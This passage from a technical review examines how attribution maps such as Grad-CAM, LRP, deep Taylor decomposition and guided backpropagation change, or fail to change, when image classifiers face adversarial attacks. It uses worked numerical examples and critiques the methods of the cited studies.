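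These signatures are patterns in the pixels, and they don't depend on whether the attack worked. The patches in this study were faint, at most 16 steps on the 0–255 scale. The four networks that Souri and colleagues attacked on CIFAR-10 still classified between 76% and 80% of the patched images correctly, but the system recognised 99.9% of them as patched. The system's high accuracy therefore doesn't show that each attack changes the network's behaviour, or its attribution maps, in a distinctive way.

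### Maps that score weights

To look for differences inside the network, Souri and colleagues used parameter-space saliency maps, a method that Levin and colleagues had introduced. A pixel map holds the network's weights fixed and measures how the output would respond to a change in the image. A parameter-space map holds the image fixed and measures how the loss would respond to a change in the weights. It gives one score to each filter, a small block of weights that a convolutional layer slides across its input. If $\alpha_k$ is the set of weights $\theta_i$ in filter $k$, the score is

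$$\hat s_k(x,y)=\frac{\big|g_k(x,y)-\mu_k\big|}{\sigma_k},\qquad g_k(x,y)=\frac{1}{|\alpha_k|}\sum_{i\in\alpha_k}\left|\frac{\partial L(x,y)}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of $g_k$ over a set of validation images. The score states how many standard deviations the filter's gradient is from its usual value.

Standardising matters because filters in early layers tend to have large gradients for every image. Suppose an early filter has a mean gradient of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and a late one has a mean of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01. If an adversarial image gives gradients of 0.60 and 0.05, the early filter scores 0.5 and the late one scores 3, although the early filter's gradient is 12 times larger. An unusually small gradient also produces a high score, because the formula takes the absolute difference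 from the mean.

For each attack, Souri and colleagues averaged these scores over the test images that were classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it. PGD, the $L_2$ version of C&W and the patch produced their highest scores mostly in the final layers, though the size of the scores differed. DeepFool's highest scores were in earlier layers, and the $L_\infty$ version of C&W had high scores in almost all layers. They report that the pattern for each attack was similar across four network designs and, with some differences, across both datasets.

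This grouping doesn't match how much of the image each attack changes. PGD alters nearly every pixel and the patch alters one small area, but both mainly affect the scores of the final layers. DeepFool and the $L_2$ version of C&W both look for a small $L_2$ change and should stop near the decision boundary, yet their profiles differ, so the margin doesn't seem sufficient to explain the profiles either.

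A high score in the final layers means only that the loss is unusually sensitive to those weights, not that the attack acts there. Misclassification alone could also produce differences from clean images, because a misclassified image has a larger loss than a correctly classified one, and a larger loss generally means larger gradients. Souri and colleagues did not plot profiles for naturally misclassified images, so the differences between attacks are more informative than those between adversarial and clean images.

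Because a filter passes over every position in the image, its score cannot locate anything. Souri and colleagues therefore also made a pixel map from the filter scores. They took a copy $\hat s'$ of the list of scores, raised the highest ones, and calculated how sensitive the cosine distance $D$ between the two lists was to each pixel:

$$M=\left|\nabla_x D\big(\hat s(x,y),\hat s'\big)\right|$$

The resulting heatmap marks the pixels that most affect the unusual filters, whereas an ordinary saliency map marks pixels that affect a class's output. In the examples that Souri and colleagues show, the heatmap highlights different parts of the image for each attack, and they conclude that every attack has its own kind of heatmap. They do not quantify this, and their system for naming attacks did not use the heatmaps.

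### Thin lines and small occlusions

Two papers from 2026 compare Grad-CAM maps under attacks that change a small share of a larger image. *XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that match images with text by altering only two thin crossing lines, which together cover about 1% of the pixels. The maps of clean images had compact peaks on the object, but in the maps of adversarial images the peaks broke up into several weaker ones, spread out, or moved to the background. This happened with large objects such as elephants and bears and with small ones such as stop signs and phones.

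In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) covered parts of ImageNet photographs with small coloured rectangles, up to a nominal 2% of the image. On a 50-layer ResNet, the attribution maps of clean images generally matched the main object, while those of adversarial images often shifted to other regions.

Both comparisons rely on selected pictures, and neither includes a measure of how far or how often the maps shifted. Gupta and colleagues computed each adversarial image's map for its adversarial label, so the change of class could account for some or all of the shift. When describing their maps, Hu and colleagues don't say which class the maps explain. Neither group shows a map of the adversarial image for the true class alongside these pictures, so readers can't tell whether the evidence for that class was lost or was outweighed by other evidence.

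An occluding rectangle that covers part of the object removes evidence even if nobody has optimised its position, so the same number of randomly placed rectangles might also push the highlight away from the object. The maps are also too coarse to show easily whether the highlight moved onto the rectangles. The standard 50-layer ResNet reduces a 224×224-pixel photograph to a final grid of 7×7 cells, each 32 pixels wide, while the rectangles in the main setting measured 24×2 pixels.

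### Highlighted regions and the cause of the label

Even a clear shift in a Grad-CAM map doesn't prove that the newly highlighted region caused the wrong label. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) state that they use Grad-CAM only to locate regions qualitatively, and that it doesn't "establish causal contribution". They generate images with a main subject and a secondary object, the carrier, so that the attack can change the carrier without spoiling the subject.

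One of their examples shows why the caution is necessary. Two versions of the attack tried to make a classifier label a picture of a cat as "ambulance", with a minivan as the carrier. Both maps for "ambulance" concentrated on the minivan. One attack succeeded, giving "ambulance" a probability of 97.8%, but in the other "ambulance" ranked only third. A map for the adversarial class shows where the image supports that class, whether or not the support is enough to decide the label.

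Jiang and colleagues tested the carrier's influence more directly by painting its visible part white. Of 1,130 images that the classifier had assigned to the target class, 597 (52.8%) lost that label. The target's logit fell in 98.3% of the 1,163 testable images. The carrier therefore usually contributed to the wrong label, but in nearly half of the successful attacks the classifier still chose that label after the carrier was painted over. In those images, a highlight on the carrier does not fully explain the label.

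Jiang and colleagues whitened only the carrier, so the experiment doesn't show whether whitening an equal area elsewhere in the background would also have changed some labels. They also located the carrier by hand rather than with Grad-CAM, so the result doesn't measure how often Grad-CAM highlights the right region.

### Changes shared by several attacks

Most often, the attribution map for the predicted class shifts away from the object. This happens in examples of Pixel Attack, the crossing-lines attack and the small-rectangles attack, on networks ranging from a CIFAR-10 ResNet to models that handle images and text. In all three cases, the class being explained either changed along with the image or is not stated, so the shift may reflect the new label more than the attack.

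The highlighted regions spread out under both dense and sparse attacks. Kotyan and Vargas saw this in saliency maps under PGD, a dense attack, and Hu and colleagues saw it in Grad-CAM maps when only 1% of the pixels had changed. A diffuse map therefore gives little indication of how much of the image an attacker altered.

Attribution maps seem to highlight the altered pixels themselves only for attacks that make strong local changes. There is good evidence of such highlighting for conspicuous patches, where masking the highest-scored pixels nearly always changed the label. The evidence is weak for Pixel Attack, where the Grad-CAM highlight sometimes moved away from the changed pixels.

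Only the PGD images have both a predicted-class map that stays in place and a strongly distorted true-class map. Xu and colleagues' badger image, altered by a dense C&W attack, fits this pattern only partly, because the attack also strengthened a region that already supported the wrong label. Dense attacks may therefore typically reverse the evidence on the object, but two image pairs from one small network are too few to establish this.

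## Maps that hardly change

Some attribution methods produce nearly the same map for a clean image and its adversarial version, even though the two maps explain different predicted classes. The network may be relying on the same part of the image in both cases, or the method may produce a similar map whichever class the network predicts. Many of these methods discard negative contributions as they work back from the output. The effect of discarding them is clear in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

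### How LRP divides relevance

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Let $a_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to neuron $j$ in the next layer up. Its contribution to neuron $j$ is then $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$. The epsilon rule divides neuron $j$'s relevance $R_j$ in proportion to these contributions:

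$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}\big)}\,R_j$$

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when positive and negative contributions cancel, but it also causes some relevance to be lost. With $\epsilon=0$, the rule gives the same map as gradient times input in a network without bias terms that consists of linear layers, max-pooling and ReLUs (neurons that output zero when their input is negative).

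The alpha-beta rule treats the positive parts $z^+_{ij}$ and the negative parts $z^-_{ij}$ separately:

$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{z^+_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z^+_{i'j}}-\beta\,\frac{z^-_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z^-_{i'j}}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1$$

Samek and colleagues write the same rule with a plus sign and a negative $\beta$, so their setting of $\alpha=2$, $\beta=-1$ is $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ in this notation. The z-plus rule is the special case $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$, which drops the negative contributions altogether:

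$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z^+_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z^+_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

As an invented example, take a last hidden layer with four neurons and a choice between classes A and B. The weights are (3, 2, −4, 0) for A and (3, 2, 0, −4) for B, so neurons 1 and 2 support both classes equally, neuron 3 counts against A and neuron 4 counts against B. A clean image produces the activations (1, 1, 0.5, 1), which give logits of 3 for A and 1 for B. An attack changes the activations to (1, 1, 1, 0.5). This swaps the logits, and the label becomes B. The three rules, with $\epsilon=0$, assign this relevance to the four neurons:

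| Rule | Clean image, explained for A | Clean image, explained for B | Adversarial image, explained for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | (3, 2, −2, 0) | (3, 2, 0, −4) | (3, 2, 0, −2) |
| Alpha-beta (2, 1) | (3.6, 2.4, −3, 0) | (1.2, 0.8, 0, −1) | (3.6, 2.4, 0, −3) |
| Z-plus | (1.8, 1.2, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) | (1.8, 1.2, 0, 0) |

Neurons 3 and 4 determine whether the network predicts A or B here, but the z-plus rule assigns them no relevance. The z-plus map for the predicted class is therefore identical before and after the attack, even though the attack reverses the prediction. For the clean image, the z-plus maps for A and B differ only by a factor of 3, and software that divides each map by its highest score would remove even that difference.

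*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives a theoretical justification for the z-plus rule. Deep Taylor decomposition treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the neurons below it. It looks for a nearby point where this function is zero, and distributes the relevance according to the function's slope there and each input's distance from that point. For inputs that cannot be negative, such as ReLU outputs, a suitable choice of the zero point leads to the z-plus rule.

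Montavon and colleagues wanted maps without negative scores, and they acknowledge that this requires assuming that the model contains no contradictory evidence. The assumption suits one of their test cases, a network whose single output indicates whether a digit from 0 to 3 is present next to a distracting digit. It is much less suitable for a classifier under attack, because the attack changes the balance between competing classes.

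### How class information disappears with depth

Two real classes rarely have exactly the same positive evidence, so a single z-plus layer would usually preserve some difference between their maps. The difference shrinks as the relevance passes through more layers. Suppose class A's relevance starts on one neuron, (1, 0), and class B's on another, (0, 1). At each step, a neuron passes three quarters of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and one quarter to the other neuron in the layer below. After one layer the two maps are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), and after two they are (0.625, 0.375) and (0.375, 0.625). After ten, they are about (0.5005, 0.4995) and (0.4995, 0.5005), too close to tell apart in a heatmap.

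Negative shares can prevent this. If each neuron instead passed 1.5 times its relevance straight down and −0.5 times to its neighbour, the total would still be conserved, but the gap between the two scores in each map would double with every layer.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) proved a general version in *When Explanations Lie*. Under the z-plus rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Under fairly mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, $C=c\gamma^{T}$. For any starting vector $v$,

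$$Cv=(\gamma^{T}v)\,c$$

so the resulting map always has the pattern $c$, and the explained class changes only its overall scale. The pattern still depends on the picture, because the activations in the lower layers enter into the matrices. A small perturbation probably changes those activations much less than it changes the output, which would explain why the map hardly changes under attack.

To test this, Sixt and colleagues used 200 images per network and compared the map for the true class with the map for a randomly chosen class. On VGG-16, a 16-layer ImageNet classifier, the two maps had a structural similarity very close to 1 for the methods that converge in this way, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Binder and colleagues showed that noise alone can lower this index, so the lower scores don't prove that the other methods' maps contain useful information about the class.

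Sixt and colleagues also replaced the relevance at the top of the network with two random vectors and propagated both down. The two results kept different directions for LRP with $\epsilon=0$ and for DeepLIFT, but for all the other modified methods their cosine similarity generally reached at least 0.99. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=5$, $\beta=4$ was a partial exception, as it converged less strongly on VGG-16 and gave rather noisy maps. The usual setting of $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ did converge, so over many layers this rule can also lose the class information that it preserved in the four-neuron example. DeepLIFT avoids the problem because its positive and negative relevance can influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues separated the two, it converged as well.

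### Heat and Blur

Brama and Grinshpoun (2020) used this stability in *Heat and Blur*. They computed deep Taylor maps for VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, and kept only the pixels that scored more than two standard deviations above the map's mean, which they describe as the top 5%.

Brama and Grinshpoun illustrate the result with two adversarial photographs, one from an untargeted C&W attack and one from a targeted L-BFGS attack, an older method that also searches for a small perturbation. For each photograph, they show two maps of the clean image, one for its predicted class and one for another of its five most probable classes, and two maps of the adversarial image, chosen in the same way. The four maps in each example are almost identical. They infer that the network preserves information about the true object even when it gives the wrong label.

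The pictures don't establish this inference, and no measure of similarity accompanies them. Deep Taylor maps for different classes of the same clean image already look alike, so their similarity after an attack is not evidence about the attack in particular. The lower layers may well still represent the object, but the maps can't show whether the upper layers use that information.

Brama and Grinshpoun's own paper contains evidence that the attacks changed how the network used the image in a way that the deep Taylor maps would not show. They also applied a variant of LRP that subtracts the relevance of competing classes. In three examples, the resulting maps of the adversarial images resembled objects from the adversarial class, even where that class was very different from the original one.

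Their defence needs only the outline of the object, so it can work without showing how the network reached its decision:

1. Classify the suspicious image and compute its deep Taylor map for the predicted class.
2. Keep the strongest 5% of the pixels as a mask.
3. Blur the image enough to destroy a faint perturbation.
4. Restore the original values of the pixels in the mask, so that the object's contours are sharp again.
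5. Classify the result.

In one example, the attack changed the network's label for a photograph of a dog to "Egyptian cat", and the defence restored the label "Rhodesian ridgeback". The main experiment covered targeted and untargeted C&W, targeted L-BFGS and Boundary Attack. Each group had 500 to 800 pairs of clean and adversarial images, except for Boundary Attack, which had 175. The network had classified every clean image correctly, and every attack had succeeded.

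Brama and Grinshpoun measured accuracy, but they considered it too crude because it treats a tiger shark labelled "white shark" as no better than one labelled "broom". They therefore adapted normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure of how well a search engine ranks its results. Each class receives a value $r$, its share of the total logits for the clean image, and the list of predictions scores

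$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_{j}\frac{2^{r_j}-1}{\log(1+j)}$$

where $r_j$ is the value of the class in position $j$. Dividing by the clean image's score gives 1 for an unchanged ranking. If the three leading classes have values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and an attack merely swaps the top two, the result is about 0.89. If unrelated classes with a value of 0 take their places, it is 0.

For the top prediction, images from targeted attacks scored close to 0 and those from untargeted attacks about 0.5. Untargeted attacks therefore often replaced the correct label with one the network had already ranked highly. Brama and Grinshpoun report that the defence restored the general context of the predictions even where it restored few correct labels, and that it moderately lowered accuracy on clean images.

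The experiments did not include a mask from an edge detector, so it is unclear whether the defence benefits from the deep Taylor map in particular.

Brama and Grinshpoun's test of an attacker who knows about the defence is also limited. They allowed the attack to change only the pixels in the mask, and with the usual limits on size it succeeded in less than 1% of attempts. They did not test attacks that look for a perturbation that survives blurring or one that alters the mask.

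### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation, which Kotyan and Vargas used for their saliency maps, also discards negative signals on the way down. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argued in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the method largely reconstructs the input image. They proved this for a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and many filters, where the map for any class $k$ is approximately the image itself:

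$$s_k(x)\approx x$$

A random filter responds to a patch of the image only if it points roughly in the same direction as the patch. Guided backpropagation adds up many such filters with positive weights only, so the components that point elsewhere cancel out and the patch remains. With the ordinary gradient, the weights can be positive or negative, so the patch cancels out too and the map is noise. For 3×3 filters on a colour image, about a thousand filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. The proof assumes random weights, so it doesn't apply directly to trained networks. But on a trained VGG-16, Nie and colleagues found that the guided backpropagation map of a tabby cat hardly changed when they computed it for other, randomly chosen classes.

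Gu and Tresp (2019) replied in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* that these maps do contain information about the class. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2012, whose photographs often contain several kinds of object. They made one map for each class present in a photograph and compared the maps in pairs using two measures.

For the first measure, they marked each pixel only as zero or positive and calculated the share of pixels on which the two maps agreed. This share was close to 1 for every pair. They then compared the average scores of the original maps:

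$$\text{average difference}=\frac{|\bar s^{\,k}-\bar s^{\,m}|}{\max(\bar s^{\,k},\bar s^{\,m})}$$

The difference between the two maps' averages, as a fraction of the larger average, ranged from 0 to 0.8, so in the most extreme pair one map's average was only a fifth of the other's. However, maps with different averages may differ only in scale. In the four-neuron example, the averages of the clean image's two z-plus maps, (1.8, 1.2, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), differ by 0.67 on this measure, but the maps don't show which neurons favour which class.

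Better evidence comes from what remains after removing the scale. For each colour channel, Gu and Tresp divide both maps by their totals, subtract one from the other and keep the positive part:

$$D^k=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{s^k}{|s^k|}-\frac{s^m}{|s^m|}\right)$$

For invented maps of (6, 3, 1) and (4, 4, 2), this gives (0.2, 0, 0), so only the first pixel favours class $k$ over class $m$. For the two z-plus maps, the result is zero at every pixel.

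They then attacked ImageNet photographs with FGSM, BIM and C&W. With every attribution method they tried except their own, the predicted-class maps of the clean and adversarial images looked the same to them. Their own subtracted maps highlighted the main object's head in clean images, but the background and other parts of the body in adversarial images.

In Gu and Tresp's example of a vulture photograph, the subtracted map stayed on the head when an attack failed, but moved to the wings when an attack succeeded and the label became "kite". The change therefore seems to depend on the new label rather than on the perturbation alone, although a single photograph is weak evidence. The map after the successful attack also explains "kite" instead of "vulture", so the wings might stand out in the clean photograph's subtracted map for "kite" too, but they do not show that map.

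Gu and Tresp also perturbed the highest-scored pixels of C&W images. Using the subtracted maps to choose the pixels restored more of the network's accuracy than using the other maps. This is evidence that the subtracted maps locate pixels relevant to the wrong label. Gu and Tresp do not present this method as a defence, and they assume the attacker doesn't know about it.

Subtracting one map from another can also make a negligible difference look important. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) had already used subtraction to make LRP maps respond to the class. Sixt and colleagues object that the underlying maps still converge. For one picture, they rescaled the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" to between 0 and 1 and found that the absolute differences added up to only 0.000371. A heatmap of such a difference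 looks informative only because the software stretches the colour scale.

### Whether stability comes from the object or the method

When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a trained network's weights, the input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps did not, however many layers were random. Sixt and colleagues later found that a bug in the code had kept the guided backpropagation maps constant when the early layers were random. After they fixed it, the maps still did not change when only the last layer was random. This result matters more for adversarial images because the last layer determines the class.

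In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained another network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network had learned nothing that would help it classify new images, but its guided backpropagation map of a handwritten 0 still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Someone inspecting the map could have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), however, reports that the result of the test with random weights depends on the task. When networks were trained on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and the maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The method can therefore reveal which object a network has learned to use, even if it can't reveal which class that object supports. *Unifying Perplexing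 Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly interprets such maps as showing the input information that a network uses, not as scores for the inputs.

If the clean image's map for the adversarial class also looks the same, as deep Taylor and guided backpropagation maps tend to, the stability comes from the method. The map may still follow the object's outline, but its stability is not evidence about the model's decision.

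A map that stays the same under attack is more informative if the clean image's maps differ between classes and change when the upper layers are randomized. Grad-CAM's maps change when the weights are randomized, and the method doesn't have the convergence problem. So when its highlight stays in place under PGD, the network's main evidence probably still comes from the same region. But that evidence now supports a different class, so the stable map doesn't show that the network's reasoning is unchanged.

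### LRP maps in Bayesian networks

Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021) found in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* that the LRP maps of ordinary networks often changed considerably under attack, even when the attack failed to change the label. They compared these networks with Bayesian ones. A Bayesian network is a collection of networks with the same design, whose weights are drawn from a probability distribution over the weights that fit the training data. Its prediction and its LRP map are both averages over the collection.

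Carbone and colleagues used FGSM and PGD to attack 500 test images each from MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, changing each value by up to 0.2. They averaged up to 100 networks and measured stability by top-$k$ overlap, with $k$ as a percentage of all pixels.

In one MNIST example, an FGSM attack failed against both an ordinary network and a Bayesian one. When the maps were made with the epsilon rule, the top 30% of pixels in the clean and adversarial maps overlapped by 0.46 for the ordinary network and 0.68 for the Bayesian one. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.3, so the ordinary network's maps had surprisingly little in common. Carbone and colleagues call the Bayesian network's maps "essentially identical", although almost a third of the top pixels had changed. This is a reason to be cautious about judgements by eye, including those of Brama and Grinshpoun and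 of Gu and Tresp.

The Bayesian networks' advantage held for the epsilon rule, the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$, and a rule that favours positive contributions without dropping the negative ones. The Bayesian maps were also more stable than those of adversarially trained networks. The improvement was modest on CIFAR-10.

Carbone and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. Natural images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and training says little about how a network's output should change in directions that lead out of it. Attacks exploit these directions, and the same gradients affect the LRP map. With unlimited training data and an infinitely large network, every set of weights has an equally probable counterpart that gives the same outputs for natural images but has the opposite gradient in these directions. The two cancel in the average:

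$$\mathbb{E}_{p(w|D)}\big[\nabla^{\perp}_x f(x,w)\big]=0$$

Here $p(w|D)$ is the distribution of the weights $w$ given the training data $D$, and $\nabla^{\perp}_x$ is the gradient in the directions that lead away from natural images. Real networks only approximate these conditions, and Carbone and colleagues suggest that this is why the result on CIFAR-10 is weaker.

Averaging many maps also reduces noise, whether or not the networks are Bayesian. Comparing the results with the average map of 100 separately trained ordinary networks would have shown how much of the stability comes from averaging alone, but Carbone and colleagues did not do this.

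The researchers tested whether the Bayesian maps were stable simply because the attacks had little effect on the output. For each image they calculated softmax robustness, which is 1 minus the largest change in any class's probability. In Bayesian networks, softmax robustness correlated strongly with map stability, so attacks that changed the output more also tended to change the map more. In ordinary networks, the maps were about equally unstable whether or not the output changed. A stable map is therefore better evidence of a stable output in a Bayesian network than in an ordinary one.

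Carbone and colleagues ranked pixels by absolute relevance, which hides changes of sign, so similar rankings are not evidence that the network used the pixels in the same way.

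## How curvature, training and architecture affect the change

Carbone and colleagues found that an attack could considerably change an ordinary network's attribution map without changing the predicted label. This can happen with gradient-based maps because their scores depend on the slope of the network's output, and the slope can change abruptly where the output hardly changes.

### Kinks and curvature

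Take a model with two pixels whose output is the larger of the two, $f=\max(x_1,x_2)$. Max-pooling layers compute this function over small groups of neurons. If the image goes from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51), the output stays at 0.51, but the gradient goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Other attribution methods react differently:

| Method | Map of (0.51, 0.50) | Map of (0.50, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
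| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (0.51, 0) | (0, 0.51) |
| SHAP, absent pixels black | (0.26, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.26) |
| Leave-one-out, masked pixels black | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) |

Averaging the slope along a path from black doesn't help here, because the first pixel is larger all the way to the first image, and the second pixel is larger all the way to the second. SHAP gives the pixels nearly equal scores, since either alone would produce almost the whole output, so its map barely changes. The leave-one-out scores also change by only 0.01, although their ranking reverses.

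The gradient map can change with or without a change in the label. Suppose $f$ is the logit for class A. If the logit for class B is fixed at 0.3, both images are labeled A. If B's logit is instead $x_2+0.005$, it rises from 0.505 to 0.515 and the label changes from A to B. In both cases, the gradient map for A moves from the first pixel to the second.

For a smooth output, curvature limits how far the gradient can change. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how each pixel's slope changes as the pixel values change. Between an image $x$ and its altered version $x+\delta$, these changes add up to

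$$\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)=\int_0^1 H(x+t\delta)\,\delta\,dt$$

The norm of the Hessian is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If this norm is at most $K$ everywhere on the line between the two images, the vector inside the integral is never longer than $K\lVert\delta\rVert$, and therefore

$$\lVert\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\rVert\le K\lVert\delta\rVert$$

The actual change may be much smaller than this upper limit. With $K=0$, as in a linear classifier, the gradient map for a given class stays the same even if the predicted label changes.

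The maximum function has no finite $K$, because its gradient jumps where the two pixels are equal. Networks built from ReLUs have the same kind of kink. Between the kinks their output is linear and the Hessian is zero, so all the change in the gradient happens at the kinks. One way to apply the bound is to replace each ReLU with a smooth curve called softplus, $\frac1\beta\ln(1+e^{\beta u})$, which bends more sharply as $\beta$ increases. The two-pixel model then becomes

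$$f_\beta(x)=x_2+\frac1\beta\ln\!\big(1+e^{\beta(x_1-x_2)}\big),\qquad K=\frac{\beta}{2}$$

The perturbation in the example has a length of about 0.014, which gives these results:

| $\beta$ | Largest gradient change the bound allows | Actual gradient change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 7.07 | 1.41 |

A low $\beta$ makes the map stable but also changes the model. At $\beta=10$, the output for both images is 0.57 instead of 0.51.

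### Changed maps with unchanged labels

Ghorbani and colleagues found small perturbations that changed an image's map but not its label. They did this on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with the input gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) reproduces three of their examples, in which the highlights moved to parts of the picture that a person would not consider relevant. Each value in these pictures changed by at most 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. Ghorbani and colleagues also tested random noise, which left the overall shape of the maps mostly unchanged.

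They also measured the angle between the direction in which the map changes fastest and the direction in which the prediction score changes fastest, and concluded that the two kinds of fragility can be orthogonal. An angle near 90 degrees is expected for unrelated directions in a large image, since two random directions in an image with 3,072 values typically differ from a right angle by only about 1 degree. In practice, it still means that a perturbation can follow one direction almost without moving along the other.

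*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) reports that barely visible perturbations can change attribution maps arbitrarily while keeping the network's whole output, not just its predicted label, approximately constant.

Dombrowski and colleagues base their explanation on the surface formed by all images with the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so its direction changes as an image moves along a curved part of the surface. They derive an upper bound on the difference between two images' maps, which depends on the largest curvature and on the distance between the images along the surface. Two images can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, and their maps may then differ drastically. For softplus networks, the bound is proportional to $\beta$, much like the limit in the two-pixel model.

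More recently, Pesce and colleagues tested ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, ViT-B16, both trained on ImageNet. They summed the absolute differences between the maps before and after the attack and divided by the total of the original map. On this measure, doubling every score is a change of 100%, and moving all the highlights to other pixels is a change of 200%. The table gives their results for DeepLIFT SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP, at mild, moderate and strong settings. The confidence column gives the average change in the probability of the originally predicted class, in percentage points.

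| Network | Setting | Map change, attack | Confidence change, attack | Map change, noise | Confidence change, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | mild | 11.5% | 0.33 | 15.1% | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18 | moderate | 52.8% | 2.33 | 49.9% | 0.93 |
| ResNet-18 | strong | 110.6% | 16.76 | 96.4% | 6.92 |
| ViT-B16 | mild | 25.9% | 0.34 | 11.0% | 0.06 |
| ViT-B16 | moderate | 109.3% | 2.41 | 56.3% | 0.46 |
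| ViT-B16 | strong | 188.8% | 12.97 | 122.0% | 2.74 |

On ResNet-18, noise of the same nominal strength changed the maps almost as much as the attack did, except at the mild setting, where noise changed them more. On the transformer, the attack had roughly twice the effect of noise at the mild and moderate settings. Plain gradient maps followed a similar pattern. At the moderate setting, the attack changed them by 61.3% on ResNet-18, compared with 52.2% for noise, and by 75.4% on the transformer, compared with 40.7% for noise.

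Pesce and colleagues observe that the transformer's predictions were more robust than the ResNet's, but its explanations were less robust. The transformer's predictions were more robust under noise and strong attacks, but mild and moderate attacks changed the two networks' confidence about equally. The study also compares only one network of each type, which is too few to separate the effect of architecture from that of size or training. It reports average changes in confidence instead of how often the label stayed the same, so some of the strongly attacked images may have changed label.

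Ghorbani and colleagues argue that such results come from fragility in the network, not from broken attribution methods. The two-pixel model partly supports them, since each gradient map gives the correct slope at its own image. But a reader who takes the map as a list of the evidence would still be misled, because the second pixel gets a score of zero even though it alone would have produced 98% of the first image's output.

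An attribution map can change even when the label doesn't. If an adversarial image's map differs from the clean image's, the misclassification may be the cause, but a perturbation that left the label unchanged might have changed the map just as much.

### Adversarial training

An adversarially trained model learns from images altered to raise its loss as far as possible within a limit $\epsilon$. For a small FGSM perturbation, the rise in the loss is approximately

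$$L(x+\epsilon s)-L(x)\approx\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1+\tfrac12\epsilon^2\,s^{T}H_L\,s,\qquad s=\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $H_L$ its Hessian. Training that keeps this rise small favours gentle slopes and low curvature in the direction $s$. It doesn't directly limit the curvature in other directions, so the gradient may still turn when the image moves in one of those.

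The maps of adversarially trained models often look more like the object in the picture. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, attribute this to robustness in general and not only to adversarial training. Their argument is exact for a linear classifier with two classes, weights $z$ and a boundary through the origin. The distance $\rho$ from an image to the boundary is then

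$$\rho(x)=\frac{|x\cdot z|}{\lVert z\rVert}=\lVert x\rVert\,|\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the weights, which are also the gradient map. For the image (0.6, 0.8), a classifier with the weights (1, 0) has its boundary at a distance of 0.6. With the weights (0.6, 0.8), the distance is 1, the largest possible, and the map is identical to the image. Robustness and resemblance to the image are thus the same quantity in this model. In a deep network the relation can only be approximate.

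The type of adversarial training may matter too. Nielsen and colleagues cite a comparison by Kim and colleagues in which training on $L_2$ adversarial images produced maps that better emphasised important features, while training on $L_\infty$ adversarial images produced maps that better identified unimportant ones.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured how adversarial training affects sparsity and stability. They begin with a bound for a model with a single layer, $f(x)=h(w\cdot x)$, where $h$ is a smooth activation function. Its gradient is $h'(w\cdot x)\,w$, and between two images it changes by at most

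$$\sup|h''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

This is the general curvature bound with $K=\sup|h''|\,\lVert w\rVert^2$. For integrated gradients with baseline $u$, the factor in front of $\lVert x'-x\rVert$ becomes

$$\sup|h'|\,\lVert w\rVert+\tfrac12\sup|h''|\,\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x-u\rVert$$

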